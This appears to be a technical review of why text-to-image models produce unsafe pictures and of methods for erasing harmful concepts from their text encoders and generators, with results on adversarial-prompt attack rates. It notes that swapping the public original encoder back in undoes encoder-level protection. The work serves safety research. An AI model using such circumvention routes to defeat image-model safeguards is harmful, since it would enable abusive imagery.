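The image generator that used T5Gemma as its text encoder produced unsafe output for 16.6% of prompts even when its training data contained no flagged pictures. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed this remaining unsafe output to the encoder, which had learned unsafe associations from its own web-scale training data. In the revised version, they conclude that the encoder "modulates but does not explain" the remaining unsafe output.

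The revised conclusion is better supported. Most of the prompts are requests for unsafe pictures, and an accurate encoder transmits those requests to the generator, so a lower rate with Safe-CLIP does not show that ordinary CLIP adds anything harmful. An encoder that discarded the prompt entirely would presumably lower the rate to the roughly 1% seen with safe prompts, but it would be odd to conclude from this that encoders cause nearly all unsafe images. An unsafe picture requires both a request that reaches the generator and a generator that can draw it, so the two causes don't divide into shares that add up to 100%.

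The researchers also tried to remove harm from T5Gemma's embeddings directly. They averaged the difference between 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts to get a direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ of length one, then took that component out of each embedding:

$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{e}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the edit, 16.8% after it, and 15.4% when a random direction was removed instead. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the edit had no detectable benefit. This counts against the idea that a single direction carries the unsafe content. The encoder could still be a source of unsafe output, since harm concepts may be spread over many directions, and InGuard did reduce unsafe output by shifting the embeddings of a prompt's words.

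An experiment that kept the encoder fixed gives stronger evidence that the generator matters. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the 0% model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of their four classifiers flagged as unsafe. Its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. In a smaller test, the Safe-CLIP model's rate rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%. Neither a new encoder nor unsafe fine-tuning pictures can account for these increases.

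Some of the floor probably comes from unsafe training images that LLaVA-Guard missed. Of the pictures it passed as safe, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. These are too few to explain the whole floor, as the paper argues, but they could explain part of it, since the paper's main result is that 1.2% unsafe images can add 4 percentage points. Retraining only on pictures that all four classifiers passed lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 13.6%. When both training sets were cut to 769,000 pictures, the rate was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with the ordinary one. Missed images might therefore explain 1.5 to 3 points of the floor, though differences of that size could also be chance.

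A generator can also assemble a harmful scene from harmless parts. Training data with no bloody pictures still contains boxers, noses and red liquids, and the boxer prompt describes how to combine them. The results by category fit this explanation. As the share of unsafe training images rose from 0% to 9.6%, the share of generated pictures containing nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1%, an increase of 87%. The share containing violence rose from 5.0% to 7.1%, an increase of 43%. Presumably a generator needs training images of naked bodies to draw them well, but can put together a violent scene from people, kitchen knives and something red. The team did not test this directly by also removing images of the harmless parts and checking whether the scenes disappeared.

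Training on real photographs did not help either. A model trained on 1.49 million photographs that had all passed LLaVA-Guard had an unsafe rate of 23.1%. This may be because the model learned to draw more convincing people and places, or because its pictures were easier for the classifier to recognise.

Classifier error could account for a sizeable part of the floor. The four classifiers flagged 9.2%, 9.2%, 16.6% and 19.3% of the same pictures from the 0% model as unsafe. If the average error rates Alam and colleagues measured applied here, a measured 16.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. The 1% rate on safe prompts shows that false alarms are rarer for ordinary pictures, but a picture generated from an unsafe prompt may look menacing without containing anything unsafe.

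Results from earlier in training also suggest false alarms. When the 0% model was a quarter of the way through training, LLaVA-Guard classified 33.5% of its pictures as unsafe, twice the final figure. A partly trained generator is unlikely to be better at drawing violence than a fully trained one, so the classifier was probably flagging deformed bodies and other faults.

Comparisons between the models are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because all four classifiers ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order. But that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the four, ShieldGemma, did no better than chance on sexual content when Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) checked it against human labels for 1,500 generated images in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.

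### Does better language understanding raise the risk?

If an encoder mainly helps by passing on the request accurately, a system that understands prompts better should produce more of the unsafe pictures that people ask for. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. They compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five unified multimodal models. They used 220 prompts from I2P, 404 from Lexica, 500 from the message board 4chan, and 30 short and 30 long ones written for research. With external filters switched off, each model generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in total.

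For the long prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool, the main classifier, flagged 28.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% of those from the Turbo version. The share flagged for the unified models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro.

Failed pictures may account for much of this gap. On 50 of the 4chan prompts, 80.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 66.0% of Turbo's were garbled or only displayed text, compared with at most 4.5% for the unified models. The moderation tool classified 99.4% of the failed pictures as safe. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, the two diffusion models failed about as often, at 75.5% and 66.5%, so the failures were not refusals. If 80% of a model's pictures are unusable, its unsafe rate among the usable ones could be five times the reported rate. The correction would be smaller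 for simpler requests, because the 50 prompts had unusually complex language.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives the following rates from a second classifier, Unsafe Diffusion, and adds another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell.

| Model | Type | I2P | Lexica | 4chan | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 10.7% | 18.7% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 38.3% |
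| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 4.7% | 21.6% | 7.6% | 43.0% | 33.7% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Diffusion | 6.1% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 49.0% | 35.0% |
| Bagel | Unified | 21.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Janus | Unified | 14.3% | 20.0% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Janus Pro | Unified | 14.4% | 31.4% | 14.1% | 70.0% | 65.7% |
| TokenFlow | Unified | 8.2% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 39.7% | 39.7% |
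| VILA-U | Unified | 20.2% | 34.5% | 38.7% | 60.7% | 44.3% |

Bagel, Janus Pro and VILA-U still look worse than the diffusion models on most of the prompt sets, but Janus and TokenFlow do not. This second classifier is less accurate, agreeing with human labels on 73.5% of 400 test images, compared with 89.2% for OpenAI's tool.

But OpenAI's tool may miss an unusual amount of unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, it flagged violence in only 33.2% of the pictures that model made from gory prompts, while human annotators found violence in 98% of a sample of 50. The annotators' result also shows that the model readily produces violent pictures when it interprets the prompt correctly.

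Testing the same model in two languages gives better evidence that understanding the prompt matters. Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both Stable Diffusion models, which could not interpret the Chinese, produced no unsafe output. Janus Pro's rate fell from 61.3% to 19.7%, although its weights and training images were the same in both tests. They also found no sign that Janus Pro, Janus or Bagel made prompts more toxic when rewording them, so these models' higher rates probably come from following the request more closely.

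Comparing the two kinds of model does not isolate the effect of language understanding, since they also differ in their training images and in how they generate images. The comparison is also becoming dated, because newer diffusion models such as Qwen-Image have chat-trained encoders and probably no longer avoid unsafe output simply because they misinterpret the prompt.

### The rise across model generations

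Newer open models tend to produce more unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 of them, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58. Hate and self-harm images increased fastest, while nudity stayed roughly flat.

Better encoders are one possible cause, since developers moved from CLIP to chat models over the same period, but many other things changed too. Later models draw more realistic pictures, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that training for attractive pictures can by itself raise the measured rate by almost 9 points. Model size alone is a less likely explanation, because tripling PRX to 3.6 billion parameters left its rate on filtered data at 16.3%. The rate for nudity may have stayed flat because developers tend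 to filter sexual images more thoroughly than other kinds.

Developers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a company may focus on illegal content and still score badly on LLaVA-Guard's broader categories. The 17 models are also not independent data points, because several come from the same developers. If chat-trained encoders gave strong protection, the overall rise in unsafe output would be hard to explain, but improvements in the models' ability to draw could easily hide a modest effect.

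## Can harm concepts be removed from the text encoder?

Harm concepts can largely be removed, at least from older text encoders such as CLIP. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) cut Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate of harmful pictures on the I2P benchmark from 38.1% to 3.5% by retraining only its text encoder. However, retrained encoders tend to convey harmless details less accurately, and anyone with the model's files can restore the original encoder.

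### Moving an unsafe prompt to a safe embedding

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most of these methods share. The developer freezes the generator and retrains the encoder on pairs of prompts, such as "a boxer covered in blood" and "a boxer resting on his stool". After training, the encoder should give the unsafe prompt roughly the embedding that the safe one had before. The generator can still depict blood, but it no longer receives an embedding that represents it.

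Let $T_0$ be the original encoder and $T_\theta$ the one in training. For an unsafe prompt $u$, its safe counterpart $s$ and any harmless prompt $b$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}} = 1-\cos\big(T_\theta(u),\,T_0(s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = 1-\cos\big(T_\theta(b),\,T_0(b)\big).$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{move}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, averaged over many prompts, where $\lambda$ sets how much the second loss counts.

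Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and the original encoder put the bloody boxer at (0.6, 0.8) and the resting boxer at (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6, so the first loss starts at 0.4. If training moves the bloody boxer to (0.96, 0.28), the cosine rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. The second loss stays at zero as long as the resting boxer remains at (1, 0). Without the second loss, an encoder could reduce the first loss to zero by returning (1, 0) for every prompt, and the generator would draw the same kind of picture whatever the user typed.

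### What each method moves and what it holds in place

Safe-CLIP, from 2024, uses this recipe on both CLIP's text encoder and its image encoder. AdvUnlearn, from the same year, instead bases its training on the generator's behaviour. According to *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025), it trains the text encoder until the generator's noise prediction for an unsafe prompt resembles its prediction with no prompt. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between these two predictions, so as that difference shrinks towards zero, even a high guidance scale has little effect. AdvUnlearn also trains against prompts optimised to defeat it, which makes it slow.

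SafeText does without a safe destination. It pushes each unsafe prompt away from its old embedding and minimises

$$\big\|T_\theta(b)-T_0(b)\big\| + \lambda\,\big|\cos\big(T_\theta(u),\,T_0(u)\big)\big|.$$

The second term is smallest when the new embedding is at right angles to the old one. In the two-dimensional example, the bloody boxer could end up at (0.8, −0.6) or at (−0.8, 0.6), which score equally well under the method. The method targets only nudity, and it relies on most other places in the embedding space not producing it. The picture may therefore have little to do with what the user asked for.

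Hu and colleagues chose angles over distances after a separate experiment on unsafe prompts. Rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of the nude body parts that NudeNet had detected in the pictures, while lengthening the embeddings by an equally large amount removed only 35.7%. An embedding's direction evidently matters much more than its length for this kind of content.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train the encoder against an opponent. A small classifier learns to tell the token embeddings of prompts about nudity from those of matched safe prompts, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The reasoning is that a frozen generator sees only embeddings, so it cannot treat two groups of prompts differently if their embeddings look the same. The paper expresses this as a bound:

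$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \;\le\; R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ are the chances that an unsafe and a safe prompt produce nudity. The term $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, across all classifiers in a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$, between the share of unsafe prompts and the share of safe prompts that a classifier flags. If the best classifier flagged 55% of the unsafe prompts and 45% of the safe ones, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ would be 0.2. If safe prompts produced nudity 1% of the time, unsafe prompts could then produce it at most 11% of the time.

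The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the unsafe group, and an attacker can write prompts that look quite different. It also requires a family of classifiers rich enough to capture how the generator responds to embeddings, whereas the classifier in TEA is a two-layer network that processes one token at a time.

TEA needs only 250 pairs of prompts and about five seconds of training, compared with roughly 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. It adjusts every token of the prompt because the concept of nudity also spreads to the embeddings of neighbouring words. In an ablation where Farashah and colleagues adjusted only the words that named the nudity, adversarial prompts succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% for the full method.

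ShieldCLIP addresses the mislabeling of harmless images as unsafe in Safe-CLIP's training data. Safe-CLIP used a language model to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones and an image generator to illustrate them, then treated all the generated material as unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and training on that pair teaches the encoder to change how it represents harmless content.

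Poppi and colleagues built a new dataset for ShieldCLIP with 195,000 generated pairs of captions and pictures, and labeled the safety of each caption and picture separately. Both were unsafe in only 52.3% of the pairs, one was unsafe in 38.9%, and neither was in 8.8%. ShieldCLIP moves the embeddings of only the unsafe captions and pictures, and keeps the rest near their original embeddings. The labels are imperfect, since people agreed with 86% of those for captions and 81% of those for pictures.

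| Method | Where unsafe prompts go | What training holds in place |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP (2024) | Towards the paired safe caption | Real captions and pictures |
| AdvUnlearn (2024) | Wherever the generator behaves as if it had no prompt | The generator's predictions for safe prompts |
| SafeText (2025) | At right angles to their old embedding | Safe prompts, in both direction and length |
| TEA (August 2026) | Wherever a classifier cannot tell them from safe prompts | The tokens of the matched safe prompts |
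| ShieldCLIP (September 2026) | Towards the paired safe caption, if the prompt is really unsafe | Real captions and pictures, plus generated ones labelled safe |

### Harmful-image rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL

The next table gives ShieldCLIP's results on I2P for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for SDXL, a larger successor with two CLIP text encoders. It also includes DES, a 2025 method that sends unsafe prompts to distant safe targets and neutralises the embedding of the word "nudity".

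| Encoder | SD 1.4, NudeNet or Q16 | SDXL, NudeNet or Q16 | SD 1.4, LLaVA-Guard | SDXL, LLaVA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1% | 33.6% | 24.8% | 33.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 8.2% | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| DES | 3.9% | 16.3% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

For ShieldCLIP, the LLaVA-Guard figures are more convincing than those from NudeNet and Q16, because those two classifiers also labelled the pictures in its training data. The encoder could have learned to suit them in particular, but the figures from LLaVA-Guard, an independent classifier, show a similar reduction.

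The gap between ShieldCLIP and DES on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is too small to rank them. On SDXL the gap is large, but the comparison is unfair to DES because its developers had released only a sexual-content version for one of SDXL's two encoders. ShieldCLIP's improvement over Safe-CLIP is clearer, and about equally due to the data and the method. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Safe-CLIP's rate falls from 21.8% to 8.1% when trained on the new dataset, and ShieldCLIP reaches 7.4% when trained on the old one.

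The rate of harmful pictures also depends partly on how the losses are weighted. With different weights, Poppi and colleagues got rates from 3.3% down to 0.7% on their own test prompts, while FID worsened from 15.1 to 19.6. The released version has a rate of 1.0% and an FID of 17.8.

The table omits SafeText and TEA because they report their results differently. SafeText removed between 98.7% and 99.4% of detected nude body parts on four sets of hand-written prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 90.2% and 97.3% on SDXL. TEA removed more than 99% of NudeNet's detections on the full I2P set for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These figures measure only nudity, while ShieldCLIP also covers violence and hate.

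Deliberate attacks are a harder test than ordinary risky prompts. Across five sets of sexual prompts, most of them adversarial, Yousaf and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 67.6% for the unprotected model, 38.1% for Safe-CLIP, 1.0% for DES and 0.4% for AdvUnlearn.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer generators can write legible text on signs and T-shirts, including slurs. Classifiers trained to recognise violence or nudity often miss the slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) proposed retraining the text encoder to address this. They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3's two CLIP encoders and left out the T5 encoder, which the model normally also uses.

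The researchers made training pairs by matching each of 337 offensive words with a harmless word of similar form or meaning, such as "scumbag" with "stuff bag", and placing the words in 218 sentence templates. The encoders learned to give both versions of a sentence the same embedding. The researchers then tested 100 offensive words that had not appeared in training, using software that reads the text in the pictures.

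One measure, the F1 score, combines the share of requested letters that appear with the share of drawn letters that were requested. The score for offensive words fell from 92.6 to 69.1, but the score for harmless words fell further, from 90.0 to 60.0. Safe-CLIP did better by this measure, lowering the score by 33 points for offensive words and 24 for harmless ones.

The paper's claim of a selective effect rests on a different measure, which the team designed. This measure counts the letter changes needed to turn the closest-matching stretch of drawn text into the requested word. The count rose by 2.05 for offensive words and by 0.75 for harmless ones, while an ordinary count over all the drawn text rose by about 4.6 for both. So the encoders became worse at spelling in general, and whether they became especially bad at spelling offensive words depends on the measure.

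This approach may not suit spelling. A slur and a harmless word can differ by only a letter or two, so an encoder that can no longer tell them apart will probably confuse many other words too. Leaving out T5 also makes the result less relevant to the complete model, since an untreated T5 would presumably still pass the offensive word to the generator.

### The loss of detail in retrained encoders

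Most studies of these methods measure quality with FID and the CLIP score. Both may miss errors such as drawing two dogs instead of three. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test with 4,081 harmless prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many objects there are or what colour they are. A vision-language model answers the questions, and the TIFA score is the percentage it answers correctly.

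| Encoder of SD 1.4 | FID | CLIP score (×100) | TIFA, overall | Counts | Attributes | Spatial relations | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 63.6 | 79.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 51.7 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 41.9 | 68.7 |

DES is the best example of the "illusion" in the paper's title. Its FID is slightly better than the original model's and its CLIP score is only a point lower, yet it loses 13 points on questions about food. AdvUnlearn loses much more on counts, attributes and spatial relations, but its FID and CLIP score already showed some of the damage.

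The damage is greater with long prompts. On 100 detailed prompts averaging 66 words, the score from another automated judge fell from 56.1 to 44.5 with DES and to 34.0 with AdvUnlearn. Systems that use a prompt rewriter routinely send the encoder long prompts.

Yousaf and colleagues also report a TIFA score of only 60.1 for Safe-CLIP, but that score may be unreliable. In their tests, Safe-CLIP had an FID of 33.4, about twice the original model's. Poppi and colleagues, who include Safe-CLIP's developers, measured an FID of 15.7 for Safe-CLIP and 14.7 for the original. Different test samples probably don't explain such a large difference between the two teams' results, so the teams may have used different versions or settings.

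ShieldCLIP shows some signs of the same problem. Its CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 0.266 to 0.255, about as much as DES's. In a separate test of classifying photographs, the retrained CLIP's accuracy on dishes of food fell from 88.1% to 79.5%, the largest drop among six datasets. People who compared ShieldCLIP's pictures with those from three rival methods usually thought ShieldCLIP's kept more of the prompt's harmless content, but the rivals may have lost detail too.

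### Contracted embeddings and the SAGE remedy

Yousaf and colleagues trace the lost detail to the arrangement of the embeddings. They first measure the spread of a group of harmless prompts, which is the average squared distance of the embeddings $\mathbf{z}_i$ from their mean $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\mathbf{z}_i-\bar{\mathbf{z}}\|^2.$$

Harmless prompts move closer together after retraining, with their spread falling to 0.80 times its original value for DES and about 0.72 times for AdvUnlearn. Their nearest neighbours also change. With DES, the overlap between each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after retraining averages 0.52, where 1 would mean no change.

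The two-dimensional example shows how the usual losses can let this happen. Suppose that the original encoder puts "a boxer in red shorts" at (0.8, 0.6), and that training moves it to (0.96, 0.28) along with the bloody boxer. The keep loss for this prompt is only 0.064, but the spread between it and the resting boxer at (1, 0) has fallen by 80%, from 0.10 to 0.02. The keep loss does not measure this drop because it compares each prompt only with its own old position, not with other prompts. The generator now receives nearly the same embedding for both prompts and may well omit the red shorts.

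DES tended to lose more accuracy in the TIFA categories where the embeddings had contracted more (a correlation of −0.86 between spread ratio and lost accuracy) and where the neighbourhoods had changed more (−0.90). TIFA has only 11 categories, and correlations cannot show what caused the loss. Better evidence comes from preventing the changes and checking whether the detail returns.

The proposed remedy, SAGE, adds two losses to DES. (InGuard's component of the same name is a different method.) The first, $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, penalises the encoder when the spread falls below its original value. The second penalises changes in the relative similarity of each harmless prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and equals one minus the correlation between the old and new similarities.

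Preserving old neighbourhoods can also bring back some unsafe associations. SAGE therefore calculates the new similarities after adding the original embedding of "nudity" to every prompt. Without that step, the average attack success rate in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

SAGE raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 75.4, recovering about four-fifths of the 4.7 points lost. The food score returned to 83.5, and the score on long prompts rose to 53.0. The average attack success rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES alone.

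These gains support the diagnosis, although contraction is probably not the main part of it. The spread loss alone raised TIFA to 74.5. The neighbourhood loss alone raised it to 76.0, which is almost the original score and higher than the score with both losses. Using both lowered the average attack success rate from 1.7% to 1.2%, which seems to be the reason for keeping the spread loss.

SAGE worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the encoder it trained scored 3.4 points below the original on TIFA and attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time. Most of the tests also cover only sexual content. When the team added violence, hate and other categories, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score fell from 26.5 to 24.9. Removing more concepts may lose more detail. TEA's results also suggest this. After it erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of pictures showing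 recognisable versions of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%.

### Would the methods work on chat-model encoders?

These results all come from CLIP or T5 encoders, not chat models such as Qwen3 or Qwen2.5-VL. The test closest to a chat model is TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which uses two CLIP encoders and T5. Retraining all three lowered the average attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%, compared with 1.1% after retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

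The recipe does not require CLIP. A developer could average the same losses over a chat model's token embeddings, and TEA already works token by token. But developers chose chat models because they convey complicated prompts well, so a loss of detail would matter more than it does with CLIP. Some chat-model encoders also accept pictures as input for editing, and retraining on text alone might not address harmful content in those pictures.

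Erasure would also interfere with detection. If an encoder gave the bloody boxer and the resting boxer the same embedding, a classifier like InGuard's could not tell them apart. A system that needed both protections would need a separate, unedited encoder for the classifier, which would take more memory and computing time.

### Putting the original encoder back

Farashah and colleagues retrained two text encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5, then loaded them into FLUX.1-dev, which uses encoders of the same design. The average attack success rate fell from 66.2% to 24.5% without further training. Some of the remaining cases were false alarms in which NudeNet flagged the bare shoulders of clothed people. On the set of prompts with the most remaining cases, the rate was 16.5% when measured with LLaVA-Guard, down from 46.8%.

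This is convenient for developers, who can protect several generators with one retrained encoder. But a user can undo the protection by swapping the original encoder back in. The original encoders are public, and because these methods leave the generator frozen, the swap restores the original system exactly. TEA's threat model covers attackers who write or optimise prompts, but excludes those who change the model's weights. The TEA paper also leaves open whether a little further training could bring the erased concept back.

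Encoder retraining therefore suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers, where users can only send prompts. It offers little protection against a determined user of a downloadable model unless the developer also changes the generator. A generator trained from the start with a safer encoder, like the Safe-CLIP version in *No Safe Dose*, might be harder to misuse by swapping in ordinary CLIP, because it has only been trained with the safer encoder. But Safe-CLIP's embeddings of ordinary captions stay close to CLIP's, so the generator might still work reasonably well after the swap.

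## What does erasing concepts from the generator itself add?

Erasing a concept from the generator prevents the simplest way around encoder-level protection, which is to put the original text encoder back. It is less clear how much of the concept is removed. Most of these methods seem to stop certain words from producing a kind of image while leaving the generator much of its ability to produce it.

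### Training the noise prediction away from a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) that needs only the concept's name. It uses two copies of the generator, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training draws partly finished pictures $x_t$ of the concept $c$, so the developer doesn't have to collect any images. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in each picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. Training moves the other copy's prediction towards

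$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ marks the frozen copy and $\eta$ sets the strength.

This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Suppose at some point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.30 with the prompt "blood" and 0.20 with no prompt. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. After training, the prompt "blood" therefore steers the picture away from blood.

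The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and suits concepts that users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains all the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when nobody asks for it.

On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and erasing nudity with ESD-u cut this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers retrained on filtered images for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417.

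Stronger erasure does more damage to the model's other pictures. At an erasure strength of $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures fell by 7%. At $\eta = 10$, it removed 92%, and accuracy fell by 34%. The team also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Churches were the hardest to erase. The classifier still recognised 54.2% of them, because the model sometimes left out the crosses and drew the rest of the building.

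### Rewriting the layers that read the prompt

Cross-attention uses two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to turn each token's embedding into a key and a value. UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculates new versions of both matrices directly, in less than a minute and without any training. For a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ of concepts to keep, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

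$$\sum_{c\in E}\big\|Wc-W_{\text{old}}\,c^*\big\|^2+\sum_{c\in P}\big\|Wc-W_{\text{old}}\,c\big\|^2 .$$

Here $c^*$ is the embedding of a replacement. For an artist's style it might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The minimum has an exact formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}W_{\text{old}}\,c^*c^\top+\sum_{c\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c\,c^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}c\,c^\top+\sum_{c\in P}c\,c^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

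Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions and that the old matrix leaves them unchanged. "Blood" is at (0, 1), "shorts" is at (1, 0), and the empty prompt is at (0.2, 0.2). To erase blood and keep shorts, the formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends "blood" to (0.2, 0.2) and leaves "shorts" where it was, but it also affects words on neither list. The old matrix left "ketchup" at (0.6, 0.8), while the new one sends it to (0.76, 0.16), so "ketchup" loses most of what it shared with "blood".

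Such side effects accumulate with many edits. When UCE erased 100 artists from Stable Diffusion, FID rose only from 14.5 to 15.1 and the CLIP score (×100) fell from 31.3 to 30.1. At 500 artists, FID was 72.4 and the CLIP score was 21.1, so the model was largely broken.

Two later methods build on this formula. RECE alternates between making the edit and calculating an embedding that still evokes the erased concept, which it then edits too, according to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the edit so that most entries of the matrix end up at zero.

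### Guidance away from unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion changes no weights at all. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the paper that also introduced I2P, add a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance already uses. The prompt for the third prediction is a fixed list of unsafe concepts, including violence, nudity and blood. With $\epsilon_u$ for that prediction, each step becomes

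$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,\big(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_{\varnothing}-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

The weight $\mu$ varies across the picture and is zero wherever the user's prompt isn't moving the prediction towards the unsafe list, so those areas don't change. In the earlier example, predictions of 0.30 and 0.20 and a scale of 5 gave 0.70. If the unsafe prediction is 0.32 and $\mu$ is 1, the result is 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.10.

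The method has four settings. The three milder ones don't change the first 7 to 15 steps, so that the picture's layout can form. On I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 39% to 29% with the weakest setting and to 9% with the strongest. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that their classifiers' false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 9%, so the strongest setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate pictures. The weakest setting usually removes superficial blood, so it would probably remove the blood from the boxer's nose even though that request was harmless.

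This approach depends on the generator being able to represent what it should avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all unsafe pictures from the training data. However, they got their best results by applying the method to Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data had been filtered for sexual content.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, replace the fixed list with SafePatch, a trained module that runs beside the frozen generator and adds a correction to each noise prediction. They trained it on unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures that keep everything else in the prompt, and on ordinary pictures for which it should make no correction. On I2P, SafePatch lowered the unsafe rate from 27% to 7%, compared with 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 20% for ESD. ESD's rate is high largely because it erased little besides nudity. It lowered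 the unsafe rate from 23% to 10% on sexual prompts, but only from 32% to 26% on violent ones.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

More recent methods borrow from the training of chat models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method first released as SafetyDPO, use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs of which one is preferable. A language model wrote unsafe prompts for 723 harmful concepts, along with a minimally changed safe version of each, and the generator drew both. For an unsafe prompt, the safe picture $x^+$ is the preferred output and the unsafe picture $x^-$ the rejected one:

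$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error in predicting the noise added to a picture, "ref" marks the original generator, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the generator gets better at reconstructing the safe picture and worse at reconstructing the unsafe one. A second loss does the same for the safe prompt, so the generator still follows harmless requests.

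AlignGuard trains a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA) for each of seven categories of harm, then merges them into one. On I2P, it reduced the rate of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 36% to 11%. The rate fell to 19% with Safe Latent Diffusion, 25% with ESD and 30% with UCE. The comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard, because these three older methods broke down when given all 723 concepts and were tested with only the names of the seven categories.

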